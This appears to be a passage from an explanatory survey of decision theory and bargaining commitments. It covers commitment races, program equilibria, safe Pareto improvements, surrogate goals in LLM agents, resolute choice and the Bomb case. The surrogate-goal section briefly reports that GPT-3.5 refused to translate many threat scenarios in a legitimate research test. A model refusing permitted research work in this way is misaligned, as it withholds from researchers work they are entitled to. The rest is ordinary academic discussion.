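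Then the predictor dares. Only now does it occur to Alice that some predictors may be "Crazy", meaning that they dare whatever she does. If her revised prior gives them probability p, her two strategies have these values:

- Always daring is worth −10 × p, because she crashes into the Crazy predictors and the normal ones swerve.
- Swerving when the predictor dares is worth −1, because both kinds of predictor then dare.

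Alice swerves if p is above 10%. If she thinks she should have considered the two types equally likely, daring is worth −5, so she changes her strategy. A closed-minded Alice would keep daring and crash.

Alice does not use the predictor's move as evidence when she revises her prior. A normal predictor would have swerved against her original strategy, so she may be able to infer from the move that this one is almost certainly Crazy. But if her revised prior assigns only 5% probability to Crazy predictors, always daring is worth −0.5, and she dares and crashes. Open-mindedness protects her from possibilities she had not thought of, but not from those she had judged unlikely.

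The proposal also lets normal predictors exploit Alice. If a normal predictor foresees that she will swerve once she has thought of Crazy predictors, it can dare to make her think of them. She then swerves and gets −1, although the same predictor would have swerved if she had been closed-minded. In a variant of the proposal, the agent keeps her original strategy whenever changing it would make her exploitable, but then Alice also keeps daring against predictors that really are Crazy. In general, no strategy can be both unexploitable in this way and best under the revised prior.

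The proposal's supporters prefer the exploitable version because an Alice who had known about Crazy predictors from the start would have swerved too. Kokotajlo objected in the comments that the race could start again. Agents could commit to strange strategies to change the priors that others reconstruct, then benefit when the others gave in. The supporters replied that this only gives others a reason to tell an agent things it would have wanted to know at the outset. Their reply justifies Alice's choice given what she now knows, but agents still have an incentive to behave like Crazy predictors.

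### Updating on computations but not on observations

Another commenter on Soto's post suggested that agents should update on what they work out by reasoning, but not on what they observe. Such an agent would pay Omega after a coin toss but not after working out a digit of pi. It would give up the gains from bets on mathematics, which the commenter expected to be rare, but it would never have a reason to avoid thinking.

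Soto raised two difficulties. One is that there is no sharp line between facts an agent can work out and facts it must observe, though Soto allowed that advanced agents might agree on a working distinction. The more serious one is that other agents may not follow the same rule. If a responder works out by reasoning alone that a proposer will offer $1 whatever happens, it takes this as given and accepts. A proposer that expects this has an incentive to become that predictable. The rule removes the responder's motive for committing in haste, but it lets agents that did commit exploit the responder.

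### Limiting what a bully can gain

A responder could reject a low offer just often enough to make it unprofitable, rather than always accepting or always rejecting it. Suppose the responder considers an even split of $10 fair. If the proposer offers $x, with x below 5, the responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5 / (10 − x). The proposer then earns less on average than the $5 it would get from an even split.

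| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Proposer's average | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 83% | $4.98 | $3.32 |
| $3 | 71% | $4.97 | $2.13 |
| $1 | 55% | $4.95 | $0.55 |

A commenter proposed the same approach for Chicken. An agent first tries to agree on a coin toss. If the other agent has committed to driving straight, the first drives straight often enough to make the other regret not agreeing. With this approach, agents that differ slightly over what is fair still usually make a deal. A proposer that sincerely considers $4 fair makes a deal five times out of six, whereas it would never make a deal with a responder that refused everything below $5.

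Refusing $4 even occasionally is subgame-suboptimal, so an updateful responder would need a commitment device to do it. Soto also questioned why others should adapt to an agent's idea of fairness when they could punish ideas that differ from their own. If each side caps the other at a different "fair" share, the calculation limits the damage but does not determine which share to use.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) also narrowed its claim after its author found a potentially fatal flaw. It first argued that resisting a bully was easy, because an agent could commit before simulating the bully. The narrower claim is that if two commitments conflict slightly, the proposed solution keeps the conflict from becoming a disaster.

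### Programs that read each other's code

Agents may be able to avoid a clash by making their commitments depend on each other. In a program game, each player submits a program that reads the other's program and then chooses an action. The programs form a program equilibrium if no player can gain by changing only its own.

In the one-off prisoner's dilemma, a player can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, they cooperate, and neither can gain by switching to a different program. But the method is fragile, because an extra space in one program would make both defect.

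*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes FairBot, which avoids this by looking at what the other program does. It cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other rather than waiting forever, which follows from a result in logic. Let P be the statement that the two FairBots cooperate. If P had a proof, both would find it and cooperate, so P would be true. They can prove this conditional from their own code. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P, so each FairBot finds a proof and cooperates.

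No general method can work out what every possible program will do. Lin and colleagues therefore use language models to interpret code approximately. A model rewrites one agent's program to do as well as possible against the others' current programs, using the resulting payoffs and software tests as feedback. They tested this method on coordination games and a cooperative foraging task. Dividing a fixed sum is a harder test, because a program that always looks for the best reply will accept the demand of a program that never changes.

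Reading each other's code does not settle which equilibrium to play either. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two AI assistants arranging a meeting. The payoffs are 3 and 1 if both choose slot 1, 1 and 3 if both choose slot 2, 1 each if both choose slot 3, and nothing if they choose different slots. If an assistant's owner expects the other owner to submit a program that demands its own favourite slot but yields to a program that never yields, the best reply is a program that never yields. If both owners reason this way, one program chooses slot 1 and the other chooses slot 2, neither uses its ability to read the other's code, and no meeting takes place.

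### Safe Pareto improvements

Players who cannot agree on who should win may still agree to make a clash less harmful. A Pareto improvement makes at least one player better off and nobody worse off. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how the players act that does this no matter how they would otherwise have played.

DiGiovanni and colleagues build such improvements from programs that renegotiate. Each program contains a default program. If the two defaults would produce a wasteful outcome, and both programs specify the same better outcome, they play that one instead. For example, the assistants could agree to replace any clash over slots with slot 3, where each gets 1.

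The players might then disagree about which improvement to use, so their programs can each specify a set of acceptable outcomes and select one from the overlap. Under certain assumptions about beliefs, players always have reason to accept enough outcomes to guarantee each of them the lowest payoff that player gets in any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if no player can do better without another doing worse. In the ultimatum game, this guarantees each player $1, which they could get on average by splitting the $10 evenly one time in five. A player that accepts more outcomes than this may lose the chance of a better deal.

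One of these assumptions is that players are certain nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate. But making a clash less costly can also make holding out more attractive. A player that gives way in the ultimatum game gets $1. If a clash would also bring $1, the player loses nothing by holding out, and two players that would have divided $10 may end up with $2 between them.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld avoid this by requiring the new game to have the same strategic structure as the old one. Each player's new payoff must be its old payoff multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. Their example is a game of Chicken in which the second player can also concede, giving the first player 8 and the second 0. The second player would never concede unprompted, but conceding produces a larger total payoff than swerving, and the players can share the difference.

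| Choices | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each payoff in the new game is half the old payoff plus 2.5. The players write "dare" or "swerve" on paper and bind themselves to real actions and payments that depend on what they wrote. For example, if the first player writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second concedes and the first pays the second 3. The players have the same reasons for choosing each word as they had for choosing each action, so they can accept the new game without agreeing on who would have won the old one.

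The ultimatum game has no improvement of this kind, even with payments between the players. Splits of $9 and $1, in either direction, already use all the money, so the new payoffs must leave both 9 and 1 unchanged for each player. Only multiplying by one and adding zero does this, so a clash must still be worth nothing.

The players can get around the problem by selling a bet to an outsider. They agree that if their announced strategies clash, they will still collect the $10 but give it all to the bettor, who pays for this right in advance. A bettor who puts the chance of a clash at 20% would pay up to $2. If the price is $2, the players keep $1 each whatever happens and get nothing more from a clash, so their reasons for holding out or giving way do not change. They must sell the right before making any other commitments, since otherwise they could raise its price by making a clash more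 likely. They must also not learn the price until after play, because they could infer from it what the bettor expects.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games for each size from three to nine actions per player. In their scheme, allowing payments made safe improvements much more common, but it generally made it harder for the players to agree on one, because payments can also shift gains from one player to the other.

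### Surrogate goals in language models

A surrogate goal applies the same idea to threats. Suppose someone threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless Bob's AI agent gives up part of the market. Bob could have the agent care as much about preventing the threatener from burning $100 as about preventing the advertisements. The threatener can then threaten to burn the money instead, which costs the same and is just as likely to work. If the agent refuses and the threatener burns the money, Bob loses nothing.

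Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models could follow such a goal. They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money. They wanted a model to give in to the second kind as often as it had originally given in to the first, without changing its behaviour elsewhere. They compared three main methods:

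- They explained the surrogate goal in the prompt.
- They trained the model further on examples of the desired responses.
- They split the task into three separate prompts. The model first decided whether the text contained a threat to burn money, then translated any such threat into an ordinary one, and finally answered the translation without seeing the original.

Training matched the original responses best and the three-step method came a close second. The simple prompt did much worse. In another 1,216 scenarios, where a model could prevent money from burning but nobody had made a threat, the three-step method changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, while training changed them by about 9. The three-step method had the fewest side effects overall, because it leaves a question untouched if the model finds no surrogate threat in it.

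The models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now several generations old. In the three-step test, GPT-3.5 refused to translate so many threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced results. The models could only give in or refuse, and no threatener had to decide whether to believe in the surrogate goal. Oesterheld and colleagues stress that the goal must be credible, since a threatener that doubts it will go back to threatening the business. An agent that cares equally about the surrogate goal and the business leaves the threatener indifferent between the two targets, so Bob might want the agent to resist threats to the business slightly more.

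### Irrevocable commitments in a fixed order

If players commit publicly, one after another, backward induction gives the result. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, study irrevocable commitments that can depend on other players' commitments. Their motivating example is smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that keep running as written, whatever their creators later want.

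In the ultimatum game, whoever commits first gets $9. The two players never clash, because the one who commits second knows that the first cannot back down.

The agent that commits first can also commit to punishing the other side for committing. British prime ministers write secret letters telling submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear attack destroys the government. A letter ordering retaliation could deter an attack if the enemy knew about it. But suppose the enemy can read the letter and has already ordered its own submarines to strike if it calls for retaliation. Writing that letter would then cause the attack it was meant to prevent.

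Landis and Schwartzbach call a game "Stackelberg resilient" if letting the players commit in this way, in any order, leaves its subgame-perfect equilibrium payoffs unchanged. For example, a game is resilient if its equilibrium is every player's favourite outcome. The ultimatum game is not resilient, because the responder gets $1 without commitments but $9 if it commits first.

Two similar systems for online sales show that resilience can depend on details. In one, buyer and seller leave deposits with a smart contract, which can check whether the seller delivered the right digital item. A buyer who wrongly disputes delivery loses the deposit. The seller can commit to withholding the item unless the buyer commits to disputing delivery even after receiving it. If the item is worth more to the buyer than the price and the deposit together, the buyer does best to comply. The seller earns nothing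 extra, so the attack would appeal only to a seller with at least a slight wish to harm the buyer. The other system is resilient. An outside judge settles disputes and sometimes makes mistakes, so a seller who provoked a false dispute could lose money.

For two players who see every move, there are fast methods for checking resilience and for finding the equilibrium of a game with such commitments. In general, with any number of players, both problems are PSPACE-hard, which means they are at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input. An agent in a complicated game may therefore be unable to work out which commitment would serve it best, even if it knows all the payoffs.

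A resilient game always stays resilient when some players lose the ability to commit. It can become vulnerable when more players gain that ability, because two players who can commit may be able to force a result that neither could force alone. A third player can sometimes block their threat by committing before them, but not by committing last, because the others have then settled their strategies and the third player would only be committing to harm itself.

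### Asking for commitments one node at a time

A mediator can use simpler commitments to prevent waste without knowing the players' payoffs. *Sequential Commitment Games* (Arieli, Babichenko and Tennenholtz, 2015) proposes a scheme in which the mediator knows only the game tree. The mediator goes through the nodes in a fixed order and asks the player at each one whether to commit to an action there. Players can see all earlier commitments and may decline to make their own. They then play the game, and the mediator enforces the commitments.

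Suppose two parties in a coalition vote on two laws, one after the other. Each party wants the other's support for its own law but would rather not return it. Each gets 3 if both support the other's law and 1 if neither does. If only one party supports the other's law, it gets 0 and the other gets 4. Without commitments, both laws fail. If the second party can commit to supporting the first party's law in return for support, the first party gives its support and both get 3.

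The order of the questions matters. In the next game, player 1 moves first and player 2 sees the move before replying.

| | Player 2 goes left | Player 2 goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 goes left | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |
| Player 1 goes right | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Suppose the mediator asks player 1 first. If player 1 declines to commit, player 2 can commit to going left in both cases, so player 1 has to choose between a payoff of 1 and a payoff of 0. Player 1 avoids this by committing to go right, and each gets 2, although both would have preferred to get 3 each.

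In a depth-first order, the mediator asks about each node immediately after all the nodes below it. Arieli and colleagues prove that for two players this order leads to an efficient outcome for any payoffs without ties. In the game above, player 2 now commits first, goes left in both cases and gets 4, while player 1 gets 1. They also construct a four-player tree for which no order leads to an efficient outcome for all payoffs, and they leave the three-player case open.

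In the ultimatum game, a mediator using a depth-first order starts with the responder's nine nodes, so the responder commits first and gets $9. If the mediator asked the proposer first, the proposer would get $9 instead. Both divisions are efficient, so the mediator can prevent a clash without knowing anyone's payoffs, but the order it chooses determines who gets the $9.

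## Whether it is rational to carry out the strategy when it costs

An updateless responder refuses an offer of $1, even though it knows that accepting would leave it a dollar richer. Its readiness to refuse was meant to prevent such an offer and has failed.

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2019) bases an objection on the principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that an agent certain of the state of the world and the outcome of each action should choose the action with the highest payoff. MacAskill thinks any plausible decision theory must respect this principle, because an agent with certainty has no probabilities to weigh. The updateless responder violates it by refusing the dollar. So does an agent that pays Omega after the coin has landed tails, or a hitchhiker who pays the driver once safely in town. But the hitchhiker was at least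 rescued because they would pay, whereas the responder has gained nothing from its strategy.

### Rational agents who cannot bind themselves

One way to defend the updateful agent is to accept that it does badly in such games but deny that its reasoning is at fault. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne took this position in 2004. Their main example was Satan's Apple, which Meacham retells as follows.

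Satan offers Eve half an apple, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, faster and faster, so that after two minutes he has offered her infinitely many pieces. A whole apple is worth 1 to her, and each piece is worth its fraction of that. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she loses her place in the Garden of Eden, a loss she values at −10. She believes that her choice about one piece has no influence on her other choices. Taking one more piece does no harm if she takes only finitely many of the others, and if she takes infinitely many, she will lose the Garden anyway. She therefore takes every piece, for a total of 1 − 10 = −9. Refusing them all would have given her 0, and stopping after ten would have given her about 0.999.

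Eve does badly because the game has no last piece, not because anyone predicts her choices. The agreement theorem for finite trees therefore does not apply. Refusing any single piece would not save her, since she would still take infinitely many others.

A plan to stop after a million pieces would not help Eve, because after the millionth she would have a reason to take one more. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne compare her to an endless row of advisers in separate cubicles, each responsible for one piece. Each adviser wants the best for her and correctly recommends taking the piece, but together their recommendations ruin her. The three philosophers conclude that "certain situations exploit rational agents who are unable to self-bind". If Eve could bind herself to stopping after a million pieces, ordinary decision theory would allow her to do so.

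Meacham calls the idea behind this defence the Binding Principle, and the three confirmed that they hold it. Under this principle, a counterintuitive result does not count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. In the ultimatum game, an updateful responder gets $1 without a commitment device and $9 with one, so under the principle the $1 result does not count against the responder's choice rule.

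### Extra options and extra willpower

The ability to bind oneself could mean having extra options. Meacham represents these with a binding tree, which gives the agent a new act at each of its nodes for every strategy it could follow. Each new act leads directly to the result of following that strategy from that node on. In the ultimatum game, these acts would help the responder only if it had a node before the offer. It would then have 512 new acts there and choose the one worth $9.

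Binding could also mean having the willpower to carry out any plan. Meacham argues that this would not help an agent that always follows standard decision theory. Such an agent doesn't need willpower to carry out a plan that agrees with the theory, and it would stop following the theory if it carried out a plan that conflicts with it. For example, an updateful responder with perfect willpower still accepts $1, because an agent that refused would not be updateful. For the defence to work, binding must therefore mean having extra options.

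### Meacham's objection to the Binding Principle

Meacham compares the principle to an earlier defence of causal decision theory. In the Death in Damascus problem, a man must spend tomorrow in either Damascus or Aleppo. Death, a very reliable predictor, has already predicted his choice and will be waiting in the predicted city. A causal agent cannot settle on a choice, because as soon as he decides on one city, he expects Death to be there and would rather go to the other.

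In a longer version, the man starts halfway between the cities, an hour's walk from each, with five hours until nightfall. Jackals will eat him if he is still in the desert at nightfall. He walks towards one city until he begins to expect Death there, turns round, and keeps changing direction until he has only just enough time to reach either one. He wastes four hours, although he could have foreseen this.

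Some philosophers replied that the difficulty disappears if the man can toss a coin to decide. If Death cannot predict the coin, the man survives half the time. Meacham objects that a man with such a coin faces a different problem, and that good advice for him does not excuse bad advice for the original man, who has no coin and almost no chance of surviving. We likewise judge a decision theory by what it recommends to people who are not omniscient, even though omniscience would help them.

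The same objection applies to binding. The responder would have done well with a machine that refused low offers, but it would have been playing a different game.

Meacham does accept a weaker excuse, that no particular rule would deserve blame for a bad result if every possible rule led to one without binding. But the responder can earn $9 without binding by following cohesive decision theory, which tells an agent to do what it would have bound itself to do. The theory also permits Eve to stop taking pieces, though it does not require her to, because there is no best place to stop.

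Defenders of the updateful agent can still answer that cohesive decision theory does better only by recommending irrational acts, such as refusing a free dollar. Meacham's argument shows that an agent can avoid the poor result, but not that it is rational to do so. Meacham concludes only that such results count against standard decision theory, which might still be the best theory overall.

### Rewards for irrationality

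Agents that take one box in Newcomb's problem usually end up richer than those that take both. Allan Gibbard and William Harper replied that this does not make taking one box rational. They wrote that "irrationality will be richly rewarded" if a good predictor gives large rewards to people it expects to act irrationally.

Meacham finds this reply consistent but unsatisfying. The reply assumes that taking one box is irrational, which the other side denies. Gibbard and Harper also tried to show that their opponents faced the same difficulty by introducing a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, in which evidential agents also take both boxes and usually end up poor.

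Arntzenius later described a case in which evidential agents do worse than causal ones. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten baseball games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win its bet.

A causal agent ignores this information and always bets on the Yankees, for an expected total of 9 × $1 − 1 × $2 = $7. An evidential agent bets on the Red Sox whatever it hears, because a winning bet on them pays $2 instead of $1 and a losing bet costs $1 instead of $2. It can expect to lose $7. An evidential agent that could bind itself before hearing the predictions would choose the Yankees every time. An updateless evidential agent would do the same, because it ranks strategies by their value under the prior.

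Gibbard and Harper's reply seems less natural in the ultimatum game. A predictor that fills boxes could just as easily reward the opposite choice, but a proposer offers $9 out of ordinary self-interest, because that offer earns it the most against a responder that would refuse anything less. Still, this shows only that it pays to be disposed to refuse, and Gibbard and Harper could agree without calling the refusal rational.

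MacAskill defends this separation between dispositions and acts. In what he calls global causal decision theory, we should judge acts, people, rules and anything else each by its own effects. It may be best to be someone who keeps promises, even if keeping a particular promise is a mistake. We can then call the disposition rational and the act irrational without contradiction.

*Dynamic Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, retells an example from Derek Parfit. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man expects the robber to kill the whole family even if he complies, so he takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational. He staggers about, saying that he loves his children and asking the robber to kill them. Threats no longer work on him, and the robber's only sensible choice is to leave before the police arrive. Taking the drug was rational,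 though what the man says under its influence is not. If MacAskill is right, an updateless responder that refuses $1 is in a similar position.

### Resolute choice

David Gauthier and the philosopher Edward McClennen reject this separation. They hold that a rational agent deliberates in the way that best serves its concerns, even when that requires an action that serves them less well. If an agent did well to adopt a plan, it can be rational to carry it out. McClennen calls this resolute choice.

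The standard example is Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, published in 1983. A billionaire will pay an agent $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, it intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make the agent painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The agent does not have to drink it to keep the money. But by the afternoon it will have no reason to drink, and if it foresees this, it cannot intend to. Gauthier and McClennen think a rational agent would form the intention, collect the money and drink the toxin, but many philosophers find it absurd to drink once the money has been paid.

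Their view looks more attractive if the cost is smaller. Suppose the billionaire asks only that the agent intend to hand back one dollar tomorrow. If no rational agent could form this intention, being rational would cost the agent $999,999.

McClennen also argues that sophisticated planners waste money by paying an outsider to make sure they follow a plan, since they could have followed it themselves for nothing. The responder that pays for a machine to refuse low offers is an example. *The feasibility of resolute choice* (1990), a chapter of McClennen's book on the subject, considers the objection that people can make resolutions but cannot carry them out. If that were true, they could not follow the plan for free, and the fee would not be wasted.

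Even if an agent can carry out a plan, it needs a reason to do so when the time comes. *McClennen on Resolute Choice* explains that McClennen wants a plan to be defensible both when the agent makes it and when the agent has to act. Gauthier offers a comparison that could justify the plan when the agent has to act, between the result of carrying it out and what the agent could have expected if it had never adopted the plan. This comparison supports some of an updateless agent's choices but not others.

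| Situation | Carrying out the plan | Never having adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| Toxin, after payment | $1 million and a day's illness | nothing |
| Hitchhiker, in town | rescue, at a cost of $1,000 | left in the desert |
| Responder, offered $1 | $0 | $1 |
| Omega asks for $100 | −$100 | $0 |

The comparison favours keeping a promise that has already brought a benefit, but not carrying out a failed threat or paying Omega when the coin has landed the wrong way. An updateless agent carries out its strategy in all four situations, so this comparison cannot fully justify its behaviour.

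Michael Bratman, another philosopher who thinks plans can give agents reasons to act, asks how an agent will view its choices at the end. Someone saving for retirement should resist one more indulgence, because after a lifetime of indulgences they would regret having no savings. A responder that takes the dollar has nothing to regret afterwards, so this test gives it no reason to refuse.

### Gustafsson's dilemma

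Johan Gustafsson argues that resolute choice faces a dilemma. When the time comes to carry out a costly plan, either the agent still prefers to abandon it or its preferences have changed.

If the agent still prefers to abandon the plan, carrying it out means choosing the option it likes less. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational, since the agent's preferences are supposed to take into account everything it cares about. Gauthier's comparison with never having adopted the plan does not help, because the agent no longer has that option. Once it has the million, it can only drink the toxin or not, and it prefers not to.

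If the agent's preferences have changed, carrying out the plan may be rational, but that does not justify acting on the old preferences. The agent has also used an option that the original problem did not include, as the man who took the drug did.

Defenders of plans can also say that adopting a plan makes it impossible to depart from it, but then the plan is a commitment device. Or they can say that the agent cares about sticking to its plans. Gustafsson asks why the agent should care about this for its own sake once its reasons for adopting the plan no longer apply.

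### Acting without an earlier resolution

The dilemma applies less directly to updateless agents, because they do not need an earlier resolution to carry out the strategy. Meacham makes this point about cohesive decision theory. When an updateless agent pays Omega, its preferences have not changed, and it is not keeping a promise to its past self.

The updateless agent can also deny that it acts against its preferences, because it has ranked its strategies the same way throughout and is following the one it ranks highest. But the responder in the ultimatum game cares only about dollars and knows that refusing will bring it fewer. The defence therefore works only if a rational agent may keep giving weight to outcomes that it knows will not happen.

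Gustafsson rules this out by assuming separability, the principle that whether an action is rational at a node depends only on the parts of the tree the agent can still reach from there. This is similar to the advice to ignore sunk costs. Somebody who has bought a ticket to a bad film should not sit through it just because the ticket was expensive.

Defenders of the updateless agent can point out that the price of the ticket does not depend on whether the buyer would leave early, whereas a proposer's offer may depend on whether the responder would accept it. Their opponents can answer that the offer is already fixed when the responder sees it, however the proposer chose it. Each side judges separability by its own account of rational choice, so neither argument is likely to persuade the other side.

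Meacham responds similarly to the complaint that an agent should act on its present beliefs instead of its initial ones. If "reasonable" means maximising expected payoff under present beliefs, the complaint assumes what it sets out to prove. If the question is why anyone should accept cohesive decision theory, Meacham answers that it is justified to the extent that it gives intuitively correct advice. This makes the theory vulnerable to cases where its advice seems terrible.

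### Bomb

In MacAskill's Bomb case, an agent chooses between two open boxes. Taking the Right box costs $100. The Left box is free, but it may contain a bomb that would burn the agent to death. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put a bomb in Left if it predicted that the agent would take Right. The predictor makes a mistake once in a trillion trillion cases.

The agent sees a bomb in Left and a note saying that the predictor expected it to take Right. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another prediction.

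To compare the strategies, suppose that the simulation also saw a bomb and that burning to death is as bad for the agent as losing $10 billion.

| Action on seeing a bomb | Ex ante value | Node value |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left | −$0.00000000000001 | −$10 billion |
| Take Right | about −$100 | −$100 |

An agent that would take Left almost always finds it empty and pays nothing. If death counts as a $10 billion loss, this agent's expected loss is 10⁻²⁴ × $10 billion, or a trillionth of a cent. An agent that would take Right almost always finds a bomb in Left and pays $100. Left therefore has the higher ex ante value unless death is worse than losing about $10²⁶. The updateless agent takes Left even when it finds the bomb there, and dies, although it could have paid $100 and lived.

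In the discussion of MacAskill's essay, Abram Demski, who works on theories of this kind, defended taking Left. Demski argued that a decision problem should include some account of how agents come to face it, and that we should judge a strategy by how well it does on average across that whole process. On this view, objecting to the strategy because a rare agent finds a bomb is like objecting to a good bet because it lost at odds of a trillion trillion to one.

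However, an important difference from betting is that the agent can still take Right, whereas a gambler who has lost usually has no choice left. The agent is more like a gambler who could leave without paying. People who think such a gambler should pay may also think the hitchhiker should, but few people would agree to be burned to death to honour a bet.

MacAskill also doubts that prior beliefs are the right standard. Suppose someone first expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has since tasted both and prefers hummus. MacAskill argues that their prior would still favour avocado. Demski replies that the best strategy under the prior is to choose whichever sandwich they turn out to like. This answers the sandwich example, but in Bomb the best strategy under the prior conflicts with the best action at the node.

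The result also depends on what the predictor's simulation of the agent saw, which, as Wei Dai pointed out, the case does not specify. If the simulation saw no bomb, the agent can safely follow a strategy of taking Left when it is empty and Right when Left contains a bomb. If the simulation saw a bomb, the agent cannot tell whether it is the simulation or the real person. Dai thinks someone who cares only about their own experience could then reasonably take Right, since this would save their life if they were real and would not matter to them if they were the simulation.

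Updateless decision theory cannot represent this kind of selfishness, because its payoffs depend on the history of the world and not on which person in it is "me". Dai accepts that this makes Bomb a problem for applying the theory to humans, who may well have such values. Dai considers it less of a problem for AI systems, because it does not seem sensible to build them with these values.

An updateless agent may also doubt what it is told about the predictor. Suppose its prior gives probability m to a predictor that puts a bomb in Left whatever the agent would do. Taking Left then has an expected loss of about m × $10 billion, while taking Right still costs about $100. Left is better only if m is below one in 100 million. Very few people could be that sure of what a dead predictor had done, so an updateless agent with ordinary doubts would take Right. This makes the theory look less dangerous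 in practice, but it does not answer MacAskill's objection, because he can stipulate that the agent has no such doubts.

### Treating the theory as one of commitment

Critics find it absurd to call taking Left rational. Elias Schmied (2026), in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, suggests that supporters can avoid this disagreement by dropping that claim. They can leave the question of which choices are rational to decision theory and offer a separate theory of which commitments are worth making, even if keeping them later is irrational.

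Schmied proposes a "great commitment" to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to in advance. Someone who makes it pays the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker case and refuses to pay blackmailers, because they would have wanted to commit to both. They also take Left in Schmied's version of Bomb, where taking Right sets off a glitter bomb that takes hours to clean up. They may believe this is against their interests but do it out of loyalty to their past self. Schmied thinks people can bind themselves like this to some extent, much as deciding in the evening to get up early can get someone out of bed. Whether anyone could keep such a commitment when facing a real bomb is a psychological question.

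This version avoids the claim that burning to death is rational, but an updateful agent has to make the great commitment before needing it. Schmied says that making the commitment is good by definition, but it has the same limits as rewriting a choice rule. It comes too late for bets the agent already knows it has lost, and perhaps for predictions made before the commitment.

Schmied replies that earlier predictions hardly matter for humans, because nobody has been predicting people's behavior accurately enough to distinguish making the great commitment from adopting functional decision theory.

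Schmied does not prefer this reading and expects it to fail in the end, partly because questions about what is real are hard to avoid. Dai raised another objection in the comments. Updateless decision theory was meant to be a single account of rationality that an agent could always follow. If its supporters say that people should sometimes make their future selves irrational, they give up this aim before anyone has shown it is impossible. Schmied suggested that rationality might instead have two parts, one for decisions and one for commitments.

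### Whether each rule would choose itself

Dai tests a decision theory by asking whether an agent that uses it would keep it if given the chance to rewrite it. The philosopher Brian Skyrms raised a similar question in 1982, about which rule each choice rule would recommend adopting. Meacham calls a rule self-recommending from a given perspective (an agent's beliefs and preferences) if the strategies the rule's followers would use are among those it ranks highest from that perspective.

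A rule should not have to pass this test from every perspective. Someone who knows that a coin landed heads, and that they will forget this before they can bet, may want their later self to bet on heads whatever that self believes. Someone who cares about happiness now but expects to care only about money later may not want their later self to follow its preferences. Meacham therefore considers only agents that update by conditioning, keep the same preferences and expect to follow their rule.

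Even with these restrictions, evidential decision theory fails the test in the transparent-box problem, where it ranks always taking one box above what its followers do. Causal decision theory fails in Satan's Apple, where it ranks taking only the first hundred pieces above taking them all. Both theories would pass in these cases if agents could bind themselves, so under the Binding Principle the failures would not count against them. Meacham rejects that principle and counts the failures against both theories.

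The ultimatum game gives a similar result when we use each rule to choose between the two rules, first before the proposer learns the responder's strategy and then after the proposer offers $1.

| Rule used to choose | Before the proposer learns the strategy | After a $1 offer |
|---|---|---|
| Updateful | updateless rule, $9 against $1 | updateful rule, $1 against $0 |
| Updateless | updateless rule | updateless rule |

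Causal and evidential agents would often choose to replace their rules with something like functional decision theory, while an agent that already uses functional decision theory would keep it. Demski counts this in favour of updateless theories, holding that the best procedure should follow the best policy, and that the best policy should take the best actions.

MacAskill rejects that link because a standard for judging actions can differ from the procedure people should use to choose them. A utilitarian, for example, may do more good by following simple rules about honesty and kindness than by calculating the consequences of every action, and this does not refute utilitarianism as an account of which actions are right. Similarly, causal decision theory could be correct that accepting $1 is rational, even if it also implies that agents should become the sort who would refuse.

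An updateless rule also passes the self-recommendation test easily, because an agent using it always ranks strategies from the prior, so seeing the $1 offer cannot make the agent prefer another rule. A rule to repeat yesterday's actions, including using the same rule, would also recommend itself, but nobody would adopt it for that reason. Passing the test shows that a rule is consistent with itself. Failing it is more informative, because before the offer arrives, an updateful responder has reasons to want a different rule, and it accepts those reasons itself.

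Meacham cautions that the definition assumes a rule's advice depends only on the agent's current beliefs, current preferences and available acts. The original version of cohesive decision theory does not have this form, though the second version does.

The value of following a decision rule also depends on how other people treat its followers. MacAskill imagines a world where people burn followers of functional decision theory at the stake, so anyone would do better to adopt another theory. Supporters usually set such cases aside as unfair, because the punishment depends on how an agent decides and not on what it would do. MacAskill objects that they have not defined fairness. Demski answers that an ordinary single-player game tree cannot represent such problems, because its payoffs depend only on chance and the player's actions. Outside such trees, an updateless agent would also choose to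 replace its rule if its prior gave enough weight to these punishers.
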